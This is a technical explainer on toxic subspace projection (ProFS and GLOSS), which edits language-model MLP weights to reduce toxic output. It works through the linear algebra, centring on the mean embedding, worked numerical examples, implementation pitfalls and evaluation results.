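# Removing a low-rank toxic subspace from language model weights by projection

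## What does it mean to remove toxicity from a model's weights?

Toxic subspace projection is a way to make a language model produce less abusive text by editing its weights, without further training. The person applying it runs a few hundred pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and records the model's internal vectors for each text. A few directions account for most of the difference between the two sets of vectors, and a matrix multiplication removes those directions from some of the weights. The edited model has the same size and architecture as the original and runs at the same speed.

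*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known version, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which finds a separate set of directions for each layer it edits. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) introduced a variant, GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), which uses one set for the whole model. Both rely on an account of how a language model produces its next word, and on a little linear algebra.

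### What the MLP layers add

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. This vector has 1,024 entries in GPT-2 medium, the 355-million-parameter model on which much of this research began. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

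The MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, in two large matrices. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the first matrix as a list of keys and the second as a list of values. Leaving out bias terms, the output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x).$$

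Here $k_i$ is a key vector from the first matrix and $v_i$ is the matching value vector from the second. The function $f$ lets positive numbers through and flattens negative ones to zero or close to it. The block compares the input with each key to get a coefficient $m_i$, then adds up the value vectors, each weighted by its coefficient. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each, close to 100,000 in all. Most contribute little at any given token. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of the values in a layer. This interpretation is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same sum.

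The coefficients depend on the text, but the value vectors are fixed weights. For any prompt, an MLP block can only add a weighted sum of its value vectors, plus a constant bias, to the residual stream. If an edit removes a direction from every value vector, the weighted sum has no component in that direction either. ProFS edits the second matrix, here called the MLP value matrix.

### Reading a direction as a list of words

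People can't tell what a vector $v$ of 1,024 numbers represents by reading the numbers. The usual solution is to treat $v$ as if it were the network's final hidden state, multiply it by the output embedding matrix, and list the tokens with the highest scores. The score of token $w$ is the dot product $e_w\cdot v$, where $e_w$ is the output embedding of $w$.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) gave the justification. Because the blocks only add to the residual stream, adding $m_i v_i$ multiplies the unnormalised probability of token $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$. The token becomes more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative. The weights therefore determine the ranking of tokens, and the input determines only how strongly that ranking applies. One value vector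 in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" among its top tokens, and another has "which", "whose" and "whom".

Such lists carry a real signal, but people also find themes in noise. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled value vectors, and of random vectors with matching statistics. In GPT-2 the students could tie 37 percent of the top tokens to some concept, against 16 percent for the random vectors. The lists are least reliable in the lower layers, since nothing guarantees that an early layer uses the same coordinates as the output. In an earlier paper, Geva and colleagues checked how often a value vector's top token matched the word that followed the text that most strongly triggered its key. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then climbed to 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected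 by chance.

### Subspaces, projections and the SVD

A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding a few given directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. "Low-rank" means that the subspace has few dimensions compared with the full space, such as two or ten out of 1,024.

An orthogonal projection splits a vector into the part that lies in the subspace and the part at right angles to it. Take the vector $(2, 1)$ and the direction $u=(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one. Their dot product is 2, so the part along $u$ is $2u=(1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $u$ is zero. With $k$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ of length one, all at right angles to each other, the matrix

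$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_iu_i^{\top}$$

picks out the part inside the subspace, and $I-P$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, keeps everything else. Applying $I-P$ a second time changes nothing.

The directions can be found with the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a matrix whose rows are the vectors of interest. The SVD first finds the unit direction whose squared dot products with the rows have the largest sum. It then finds the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. These directions are the right singular vectors, and the square root of each sum is the corresponding singular value. For example, if the rows are $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the first singular vector lies along the horizontal axis, with singular value $\sqrt{18}\approx 4.2$, and the second lies along the vertical axis, with singular value 1. The SVD ranks the horizontal axis first even though the average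 of the rows has no horizontal component, because a row and its negative contribute equally to the sum.

### From gender directions to toxic vectors

The idea of removing a concept by removing a direction is older than large language models. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied it to word embeddings, fixed tables that assign one vector to each word, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Their main table, trained on Google News, completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They found a low-dimensional gender subspace from pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and removed it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Words that are gendered by definition kept their gender component. Exempting words is easy in a table with one vector per word, but a matrix inside a transformer has no row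 for "nurse". A projection applied there acts on every text that passes through, so the choice of directions, rather than a list of exempt words, has to protect what should be kept.

Shikha Bordia and Samuel Bowman applied the approach to word-level language models in 2019, again for gender bias, and Uppaal and colleagues credit them with approximating a subspace through differences of embeddings. Toxicity posed a new difficulty because offensive words have no natural counterparts like "he" for "she". In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) created counterparts by masking words in toxic sentences one at a time. They always chose the word whose removal most lowered a classifier's estimate of toxicity, and stopped when that estimate fell below 0.25. They then encoded both versions with BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors,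 took the differences, and ran a principal component analysis (a close relative of the SVD that first subtracts the average). Here the two methods coincide because they included the negative of every difference, which made the average zero.

Wang and colleagues report that almost no toxic representations remained after they removed the resulting subspace. They judged this by whether a classifier could still recognise toxic sentences from their vectors. They deliberately generated no text, arguing that a decoding step would make it harder to tell what caused any improvement, so they did not test whether a model would write differently.

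The following year, Geva and colleagues made GPT-2's output less toxic without changing its value vectors. They picked ten vectors whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high value during generation. This cut the share of toxic completions from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, while a filter that banned a list of bad words cut it only to 46.9 percent.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the harmful value vectors in GPT-2 medium. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that is little more than one direction in the last layer's residual stream, on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out comments. They then searched for the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The top tokens of vector 770 in layer 19 include swear words,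 "garbage" and "trash". Those of vector 771 in layer 12 are "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", so the vectors cover insults as well as obscenity. An SVD of the 128 closest vectors gave a few directions that summarize them.

To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, Lee and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of one of them from the last layer during generation. The toxicity of continuations, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 45.3 to 30.5 with vector 770, to 26.8 with the first summary direction and to 24.5 with the probe. This is causal evidence that the directions influence toxic output. But subtraction is cruder than projection because it shifts every token's vector by the same amount, including those that had no toxic component.

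### From bypassing to removal

Lee and colleagues mainly studied direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method that researchers usually compare ProFS with. DPO trains a model by gradient descent on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, making the preferred one more probable and the other less so. It measures both changes against a frozen copy of the original model and needs no separate model of what people prefer.

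Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs for this training. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the non-toxic continuations, and a version of GPT-2 steered by the toxicity probe generated the toxic ones. ProFS later drew on the same pairs, but its paper marks the toxic continuation with a plus sign, whereas Lee and colleagues use the plus sign for the non-toxic one, as is usual in preference training.

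Lee and colleagues found that DPO reduced the toxicity of GPT-2 medium to 20.8 but hardly changed its weights and left the toxic value vectors in place. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it no longer matched the keys that trigger those vectors. Multiplying seven of these keys by ten undid the effect of the training and returned toxicity to 45.8. Lee and colleagues asked whether one could eliminate a model's undesirable regions instead of bypassing them.

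ProFS tries to remove toxicity by editing the weights once, before the model is deployed. It estimates a few toxic directions from preference pairs and projects them out of the MLP value matrices in the middle and upper layers. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. According to their project page, this is the same paper as *DeTox: Toxic Subspace Projection for Model Editing*, the title under which the work first circulated.

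Removing toxicity from the weights literally means only that the weighted sums in the edited MLP blocks can no longer contain anything along the chosen directions, however strongly a prompt activates their keys. The edit does not change the attention blocks, the MLP blocks of lower layers or the keys. Whether the model has lost toxicity in any fuller sense is an empirical question.

### How toxicity and damage are measured

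Nearly all of the evidence comes from one set of prompts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentences from English web text, cut each in half, and had several language models continue the first half. For 1,225 of these prompts, each of the five unmodified models they tested produced at least one extremely toxic continuation. Some of the prompts are already toxic, while others end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". Lee and colleagues used 1,199 such prompts as their challenge set, and both the ProFS paper and *Projecting Out the Malice* follow them. Because these prompts tend to provoke toxic text, scores on them are weak evidence of how often a model is abusive in ordinary use.

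A classifier then rates the continuations. Gehman and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues, used Perspective API, a commercial service that counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a conversation. Uppaal and colleagues used Detoxify, so their toxicity scores are not directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. Gehman and colleagues warn that automatic classifiers rely heavily on swear words and slurs, and overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. When they rated 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, their ratings agreed with Perspective's in 80 percent of pairwise comparisons, with a correlation of 0.65. A classifier that relies too heavily on certain words tends to overstate how much toxicity an edit removes if the edit works by suppressing those words.

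Uppaal and colleagues report their toxicity figures with a percent sign, for instance 48.00 for unedited GPT-2 medium. These figures could be the average classifier score times 100 or the share of continuations the classifier calls toxic. They are probably averages, though the paper does not say so outright. It describes scoring the continuations, with higher scores indicating more toxic ones, and its description of the evaluation gives no cut-off, which a share would require. The two measures can respond very differently to the same edit. If an edit moved every continuation from a score of 60 to one of 45, the average would fall by a quarter, while the share above a cut-off of 50 would drop from 100 percent to zero.

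Lowering toxicity is not useful if the model can no longer write English, so the papers also report perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next words in a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. For larger models, Uppaal and colleagues also report the average score on seven question-answering and reasoning tests. Perplexities, too, are comparable only within a paper. For the same unedited GPT-2 medium, on text from the same collection, Lee and colleagues report 21.7 and Uppaal and colleagues report 29.70.

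## How does the edit work, step by step?

ProFS requires the model's weights, a set of preference pairs, and two settings, the rank $k$ and the starting layer $L_0$. The edit removes $k$ directions at every layer from $L_0$ through the last layer, $L$. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) used 500 pairs in the main experiments of *DeTox*. They removed two directions per layer from GPT-2 medium and ten per layer from four models with six to seven billion parameters, always starting in the middle layers.

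The two texts in a pair share an opening. In one pair, both start with "NY 92 begins as a". The non-toxic text then mentions a short film and a series of interviews, while the toxic one continues with "dumpster fire in a garbage dump" and an obscenity. Other pairs are less clear-cut. After "National netball associations have", the supposedly toxic text reports that the associations have cancelled a tournament, which is not offensive.

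### From pairs to a projection filter

Uppaal and colleagues assume that a text's vector at any layer is roughly the sum of three parts, which reflect frequent tokens, toxicity, and topic. Matched texts should have about the same topic part, so subtracting one text's vector from the other's cancels most of that part.

The procedure therefore starts by running all the texts through the model and recording one vector per text at each layer. At layer $\ell$, the toxic vectors form the rows of a matrix $X_\ell^+$ and the non-toxic ones the rows of $X_\ell^-$. With 500 pairs and GPT-2 medium, each matrix has 500 rows and 1,024 columns. The difference matrix is

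$$T_\ell^0 = X_\ell^+ - X_\ell^-.$$

The next step is centring. Let $\mu$ be the average of the rows of $X_\ell^-$, written as a column. Then

$$T_\ell = T_\ell^0\left(I-\frac{\mu\mu^{\top}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right).$$

This removes the component along $\mu$ from every difference, so that the edit won't damage the model's use of stop words and punctuation, which $\mu$ mostly encodes. Every row of $T_\ell$ is now orthogonal to $\mu$, and so is every direction that the SVD extracts from those rows.

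The SVD factorises the centred matrix as $T_\ell = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The first $k$ columns of $V$ are the leading right singular vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ (not to be confused with the value vectors of the MLP), and their span is the toxic subspace at this layer. The matrix that projects onto it is

$$P_\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_iv_i^{\top}.$$

An SVD routine may return either $v_i$ or $-v_i$. The choice doesn't affect $P_\ell$, because the two minus signs cancel in the product $v_i v_i^\top$. However, anyone who checks a direction by listing its top tokens may miss the swear words, since a flipped sign puts them at the bottom of the list.

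Finally, the projection filter multiplies the MLP value matrix $W_\ell$, whose columns are the value vectors:

$$W_\ell^{\text{edited}} = (I-P_\ell)\,W_\ell.$$

The filter removes the toxic-subspace component from all 4,096 value vectors in a GPT-2 medium layer, whether or not their top tokens look toxic, and leaves the rest of each vector unchanged. The change to the matrix, $-P_\ell W_\ell$, has rank at most $k$ but can alter every entry.

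A simpler alternative would be to delete only the toxic value vectors. *Projecting Out the Malice* reports that setting the coefficients of the 500 most toxic value vectors to zero lowered the toxicity score by only 8 points in GPT-2 medium and 4 points in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. The paper's explanation is that the remaining vectors can still add up to toxic output. That is plausible, but 500 vectors are only about half a percent of those in GPT-2 medium, so the test doesn't rule out that deleting more would work. Projection doesn't require deciding which vectors are toxic.

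Uppaal and colleagues describe the method as a loop that estimates the subspace at one layer, edits that layer and moves up to the next. They also state that the method requires only one forward pass, so all the subspaces come from the unedited model, and the texts don't go through it again after each edit. As a result, once the lower layers have been edited, layer 20 receives slightly different vectors from the ones used to compute its filter.

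### A worked example

Suppose that the residual stream has just three entries, which stand for frequent tokens, toxicity and topic. Four pairs give these vectors:

| Non-toxic | Toxic | Difference | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 1) | (13, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (10, 0, −1) | (13, 3, −1) | (3, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| (10, 0, 2) | (14, 2, 2) | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (10, 0, −2) | (14, 3, −2) | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

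The topic varies from pair to pair but is the same within each pair, so it cancels out in the differences. The frequent-token entry remains because the toxic texts happen to have more of it. The average of the non-toxic vectors is $\mu=(10,0,0)$, so projecting the differences off $\mu$ sets their first entry to zero and leaves only the toxic axis.

The SVD of the centred rows has one nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{4+9+4+9}=\sqrt{26}\approx 5.1$, with direction $v_1=(0,1,0)$. With $k=1$, the filter $I-P$ sets the second entry of a vector to zero and keeps the other two. The value vectors $(4,3,1)$ and $(4,-3,1)$ both become $(4,0,1)$, although the second pointed away from toxicity. The filter removes the whole axis, so the model also loses anything it used the opposite direction for.

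The model can still produce an offensive word after this edit. Suppose the word's output embedding is $(0.2,0.9,0.3)$, and that we ignore the normalisation the model applies before the output. With a coefficient of 1, the original value vector adds $0.8+2.7+0.3=3.8$ to the word's score, which multiplies its unnormalised probability by $e^{3.8}\approx 45$. The edited vector still adds $0.8+0.3=1.1$ from the other two axes, which multiplies the unnormalised probability by about 3. The share of a real word's score that lies inside the removed subspace varies from word to word.

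### What an implementer has to settle

The formulas leave several practical decisions open. One is how to get the sentence embedding the algorithm needs, since a transformer produces one vector per token. Uppaal and colleagues say on their project page that they use the last token's vector. This is a natural choice for models of this type, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

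The drawback is that the last vector also depends on the word where the text stops. The sample pairs in the paper often break off mid-sentence. The two netball texts, as printed, end with "many" and "in", so the difference between their vectors reflects those words as well as any toxicity. The SVD reduces this problem to the extent that the effects of the final words vary from pair to pair while the toxic direction recurs. Averaging over all tokens would make the ending matter less, but it would also dilute the toxic signal, because the shared opening produces identical vectors in both texts and adds nothing to the contrast.

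Software that processes texts in batches usually pads the shorter ones to a common length. If the padding comes at the end, the last position in a shorter text holds a filler token, so the code has to find the last real token instead.

Another choice is whether to compare the residual stream or the outputs of the MLP blocks. Uppaal and colleagues collect hidden embeddings, which they denote with the same symbol as the residual stream. *Projecting Out the Malice* presents its extraction step as following ProFS but contrasts the MLP outputs. Both vectors have the same length, so the edit will run with either. The residual stream at layer 20 contains toxic material that layer 12 added, even if the MLP at layer 20 adds none of its own. The MLP output contains only what the block being edited contributes for that text, so it seems the more direct guide to that block's effect. The residual stream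 is closer to what the model finally uses for its prediction.

Anyone who uses the residual stream also has to keep track of how the layers are numbered. In the notation of Uppaal and colleagues, $x_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, before that layer's MLP has added anything. Hugging Face's software returns the hidden states as a list that starts with the token embeddings, so it's easy to end up one layer off. This may hardly matter in the middle of the network, since the top toxic directions at layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 medium are almost identical, according to *Projecting Out the Malice*.

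The definition of $\mu$ matters more. In the paper it is the average of the non-toxic embeddings, while the project page describes it as the mean of the differences. In the worked example, the mean difference is $(3.5,2.5,0)$, which has a large toxic component, so projecting the rows off it would remove most of the signal that the SVD is supposed to find. The top direction would then be about $(0.58,-0.81,0)$, with a singular value of 1, and the edit would have almost no effect on toxicity, changing the value vector from $(4,3,1)$ to about $(4.07,2.91,1)$. An appendix to the paper has a third version, which takes the SVD of the uncentred differences, discards the first direction and keeps the next $k$. In the example, this gives the same useless direction. The example is artificial, and the definitions would agree if the average non-toxic embedding and the main direction of the differences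 coincided. Nothing in the procedure ensures this, so the average of the non-toxic embeddings is the safer definition to implement.

A mistake in matrix orientation can produce no error message, although multiplying the value matrix on the wrong side fails immediately because the dimensions don't match. Uppaal and colleagues treat value vectors as columns, so the filter goes on the left of $W$. *Projecting Out the Malice* treats them as rows, so the equivalent edit is $W(I-P)$. Hugging Face's GPT-2 also stores them as rows, in a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, but its version of Mistral 7B, one of the larger models that Uppaal and colleagues edited, stores them as columns.

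In the formula for the edit, Uppaal and colleagues write the matrix with the subscript $K$, which they otherwise use for the key matrix, although their text makes clear that they mean the value matrix. Hugging Face's GPT-2 stores the key matrix as 1,024 by 4,096, so a programmer who follows the subscript literally can multiply it by $I-P$ from the left without getting an error. This different edit would stop the MLP from detecting the toxic directions in its input, but the MLP could still write them to its output.

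GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT add a fixed bias vector $b$ after multiplying by the value matrix, while Mistral and Qwen3 do not. The published formula changes only $W$, so if $b$ has a component in the toxic subspace, the edited block still adds that component at every token. Replacing $b$ with $(I-P)b$ would make the output fully orthogonal to the subspace. Because the bias is the same for every text, it cannot by itself make the model respond abusively to one prompt and politely to another, but it can shift the scores of offensive words everywhere.

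Many recent models, including Mistral and Qwen3, have gated MLP blocks with three matrices instead of two:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(f(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate and up matrices together determine the coefficients, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ turns them into a vector for the residual stream. The columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ are the value vectors, so the edit changes this matrix.

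Gating is another reason to remove a direction from every value vector. A negative coefficient reverses the value vector it multiplies. In GPT-2 a coefficient can't fall below about −0.17, but in a gated block it can be strongly negative. In one of the Qwen3 examples in *Projecting Out the Malice*, a value vector in layer 20 has harmless word fragments as its top tokens, but the reversed vector's top tokens are swear words. A search for vectors whose top tokens look toxic would miss this vector, whereas the projection removes its toxic component whatever the coefficient's sign.

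### Time, memory and inference

The calculation is fast. Uppaal and colleagues timed both methods with 500 pairs on GPT-2 medium, using a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. ProFS took 16.26 seconds and DPO took 187.15, more than eleven times as long. *ProFS Editing for Safety*, the documentation for the edited GPT-2 medium, gives a similar time of 15.17 seconds.

Most of the saving comes from not training. ProFS runs each text through the model once and then factorises some fairly small matrices, whereas DPO goes through the data repeatedly. Peak graphics card memory was about the same, at 9.6 gigabytes for ProFS and 10.0 for DPO, but ProFS needed roughly twice as much of the computer's ordinary memory, 6.8 gigabytes against 3.5.

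These figures are for applying the edit once, with the settings already chosen. Uppaal and colleagues selected the rank by cross-validation, which requires making several edits and evaluating each. For a model as small as GPT-2 medium, generating and scoring the test continuations could easily take longer than the edit. In total, they ran about 150 experiments with the two methods, which took about nine hours on the graphics card, not counting evaluation.

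Filtering the output of an MLP block at every token would give $(I-P)(Wm)$, where $m$ is the vector of coefficients. This equals $((I-P)W)m$, so one can compute $(I-P)W$ in advance and store it in place of $W$. The edited model therefore runs as fast as the original. For testing, it may be more convenient to filter the outputs while the model runs, since the filter can be switched on and off, and to change the weights only once the settings are final.

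The projection discards information, so the original weights can't be recovered from the edited ones alone. But the discarded part is small. For GPT-2 medium with $k=2$, reconstructing each layer's original matrix of 4.2 million numbers requires only 10,240 numbers in addition to the edited weights. These are the entries of the two singular vectors and the 4,096 pairs of components along them.

### What can still write along the removed directions

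The output of a transformer layer is the sum of everything that has gone into the residual stream so far. Just before the final normalisation, the vector for a token is

$$x_{\text{final}}=x_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}A_\ell+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}M_\ell,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial embedding (with its position added, in GPT-2), and $A_\ell$ and $M_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Suppose that an edit removes the same direction $v$ from the MLP blocks at every layer from $L_0$ up, biases included. The final component along $v$ is then

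$$v\cdot x_{\text{final}}=v\cdot x_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}v\cdot A_\ell+\sum_{\ell<L_0}v\cdot M_\ell.$$

The edited MLP blocks no longer add anything in the toxic subspace, but the embeddings, all of the attention blocks and the lower MLP blocks still can. The edit also doesn't erase what is already in the residual stream, so a toxic component that an MLP wrote at layer 5 passes through the edited layers intact unless something else cancels it.

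The embeddings matter most when the prompt is abusive. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so a swear word in the prompt enters the residual stream as the same vector that scores that word at the output. An attention block can copy information from that position to later ones, where it may raise the probability of the same word or similar ones. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that their method deals only with the MLP layers, and on the project page they call attention heads "equally important" for how a model applies its knowledge.

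ProFS also estimates a separate subspace for each layer, so a later layer can still write along a direction removed from an earlier one. In the worked example, suppose the edit removes the toxic axis $(0,1,0)$ from layer 15 but, because the estimate for layer 16 is noisy, removes $(0,0.8,0.6)$ there. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A value vector $(4,3,1)$ at layer 16 has a dot product of 3 with the direction removed from that layer, so the filter turns it into $(4,0.6,-0.8)$. The edited vector still writes 0.6 along the toxic axis, a fifth of the original amount, and its topic component has changed from 1 to $-0.8$.

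How often this happens depends on how closely the subspaces agree. *Projecting Out the Malice* found cosine similarities close to 1 between the top directions of some neighbouring layers but much lower ones between others, including pairs whose directions both looked toxic. GLOSS avoids this mismatch by using a single shared subspace, although the embeddings and attention blocks can still write along its directions.

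Later layers could also undo some of the effect, because their unedited keys now receive a different residual stream and so produce different coefficients. Uppaal and colleagues have some evidence that this compensation is small. They edited layers 11 to 24 of GPT-2 medium one at a time, measured how the probabilities of certain tokens changed, and added up the changes. The total was close to the change from editing all those layers together. If layer 12 had been replacing most of what layer 11 no longer wrote, editing either one alone would have had little effect, and editing both would have had a much larger effect than the sum of the two separate edits. However, they compared only a few strongly affected tokens in one small model. The effects of small changes to a network also tend to add up whatever the mechanism, so the result doesn't rule out compensation when the edit changes the stream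 more drastically.

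## Why is a shared component removed first?

Toxic and non-toxic texts can differ in ways unrelated to toxicity, and an edit that also removes those differences can damage the model. Removing the difference along the shared component $\mu$ would do the most harm. Uppaal and colleagues therefore remove $\mu$ from the differences before computing the edit. They justify this step with a factor model, a statistical model that explains many measured numbers through a few hidden quantities.

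### The factor model

For pair $i$ at a given layer, the model is

$$\begin{aligned}x_i^+&=a_i^+\mu+Bf_i+\tilde B\tilde f_i+u_i^+\\ x_i^-&=a_i^-\mu+\tilde B\tilde f_i+u_i^-.\end{aligned}$$

The numbers $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ give the amount of the shared component in each text. The columns of $B$ are $k$ toxic directions, and $f_i$ lists how much of each the toxic text contains. $\tilde B$ and $\tilde f_i$ do the same for context, which includes the topic, and the $u$ terms are noise. Both texts have the same context part, but only the toxic one has a $Bf_i$ term. Subtracting gives

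$$x_i^+-x_i^-=(a_i^+-a_i^-)\mu+Bf_i+(u_i^+-u_i^-).$$

The context cancels, but the shared component cancels only if both texts contain exactly the same amount of it. Because $\mu$ is a long vector, even a modest mismatch leaves a large remainder. In the worked example, $\mu$ has length 10 and the toxic texts contain 1.3 or 1.4 times as much of it as the average non-toxic text. That leaves 3 or 4 units along the frequent-token axis, compared with 2 or 3 units of toxicity.

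Centring removes each row's component along $\mu$, leaving only $B^*f_i$ and noise, where $B^*$ is $B$ with its component along $\mu$ removed. Without noise, and if the pairs differed enough in their toxic content to involve all $k$ directions, the first $k$ singular vectors would span the same space as the columns of $B^*$.

The subspace found after centring differs slightly from the one the model started with. If a toxic direction overlaps with $\mu$, centring discards the overlap, so the edit can't remove it. If the toxic direction in the example were $(0.6,0.8,0)$, centring would leave only $(0,1,0)$. The edit would then turn the purely toxic value vector $(3,4,0)$ into $(3,0,0)$, which keeps more than half its length. Protecting $\mu$ therefore also preserves anything toxic that looks like ordinary frequent-token information.

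*Projecting Out the Malice* rules this out by assumption. In its version of the model, the toxic directions, the context directions and $\mu$ are at right angles to one another, and the amount of toxicity is independent of the context. If the directions overlapped, removing the toxic ones would also remove some context, and if toxicity depended on context, a topic that often accompanies toxicity could be mistaken for part of it. The paper also multiplies $Bf_i$ by a number $\alpha$ that measures how strongly a layer expresses toxicity. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the differences are mostly noise.

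### Is there one shared component?

The model uses the same $\mu$ for both kinds of text. To check this, Uppaal and colleagues took 500 pairs and averaged the toxic embeddings and the non-toxic embeddings separately at each layer of GPT-2 medium. The two averages pointed in almost the same direction at every layer.

They also looked up the top tokens of $\mu$. At layer 14 these are punctuation marks and words like "and", "the" and "in". The list is nearly the same at layer 16, and at layer 14 with a different sample of 500 pairs. This is plausible, because averaging over hundreds of unrelated texts cancels out their topics and leaves what they have in common. Almost any English text can continue with a comma or "the", so tokens like these remain after averaging.

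The agreement between the averages supports using one $\mu$ for both kinds of text, but it doesn't show that $\mu$ accounts for most of the difference between them. Two long vectors with a large component in common will always be nearly parallel, even if the difference between them points in another direction. In the worked example, the averages $(10,0,0)$ and $(13.5,2.5,0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the difference between them contains 2.5 units of toxicity.

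Uppaal and colleagues nevertheless state that $\mu$ coincides with the first singular vector of the uncentred difference matrix. They instead report comparing the toxic average with the top singular vector of the toxic embeddings, and the non-toxic average with the top singular vector of the non-toxic embeddings. In the worked example, the top singular vector of the non-toxic embeddings is exactly the frequent-token axis, but the top singular vector of the differences is not.

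### What happens without centring

In the worked example, the leading direction of the uncentred differences is about $(0.81,0.58,0)$, with a singular value of $\sqrt{75}\approx 8.7$. This direction is about 66 percent frequent-token and 34 percent toxic, measured by its squared entries.

Projecting it out turns the value vector $(4,3,1)$ into roughly $(-0.07,0.09,1)$, which removes almost all of both the toxic component and the frequent-token component. The edit also damages vectors that had no toxic component. For instance, $(4,0,1)$ becomes about $(1.35,-1.89,1)$, losing two-thirds of its frequent-token component and gaining a negative toxic one.

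Uppaal and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs:

| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| Edited with centring | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| Edited without centring | 9.91 | 94.89 |

Without centring, the toxicity score is much lower but perplexity is more than three times that of the original model. The results also vary more with the sample of pairs. Across three runs, the standard deviation of perplexity was 14.51 without centring and 0.28 with it.

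Editing the model without centring badly damages the text it generates. Given "The quick brown fox", the model edited with centring completes the familiar sentence, while the one edited without it continues with "urchin" and an invented Latin name. Given "Bloody", the model edited without centring writes "Sunday" and then repeats a meaningless code.

A score of 9.91 therefore shouldn't count as better detoxification. A toxicity classifier tends to give gibberish a low score, so a broken model can score low even if it can still produce offensive text. In one of the printed samples, the model edited without centring still follows "Holy" with an obscenity, while the model edited with centring writes "School of Medicine", though a single completion is weak evidence.

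The ablation is the best evidence that the edit has to exclude something like $\mu$, but it covers only one small model and doesn't compare ways of computing $\mu$.

### Projecting off the mean and subtracting the mean

In statistics, centring a matrix usually means subtracting the average row from every row. For the difference matrix, this would remove any toxic shift that the pairs share. If every toxic text differed from its partner by the same toxic vector, all the rows would become zero and the SVD could not recover that vector's direction. Removing each row's component along $\mu$ instead would preserve the vector, except for its own component along $\mu$.

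In the worked example, subtracting the average difference $(3.5,2.5,0)$ leaves four rows of the form $(\pm0.5,\pm0.5,0)$. The frequent-token and toxic axes now both have a singular value of 1, so the SVD does not rank the toxic axis higher. The subtraction has removed most of the toxic signal but left the variation along $\mu$.

With real pairs the loss would be smaller, because the texts differ in how toxic they are. Suppose half of the toxic texts shift by 2 units along a toxic direction and the other half don't shift at all. Subtracting the mean changes the shifts to $+1$ and $-1$, which preserves half of the sum of squares that the SVD uses. The direction may still rank first, but by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by including the negative of every difference.

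It isn't clear which operation GLOSS uses. *Projecting Out the Malice* says it applies "mean-centering" to the difference matrix but gives no formula in its description of the step or its algorithm listing. The term literally means subtracting the average difference, but the paper presents the step as following ProFS.

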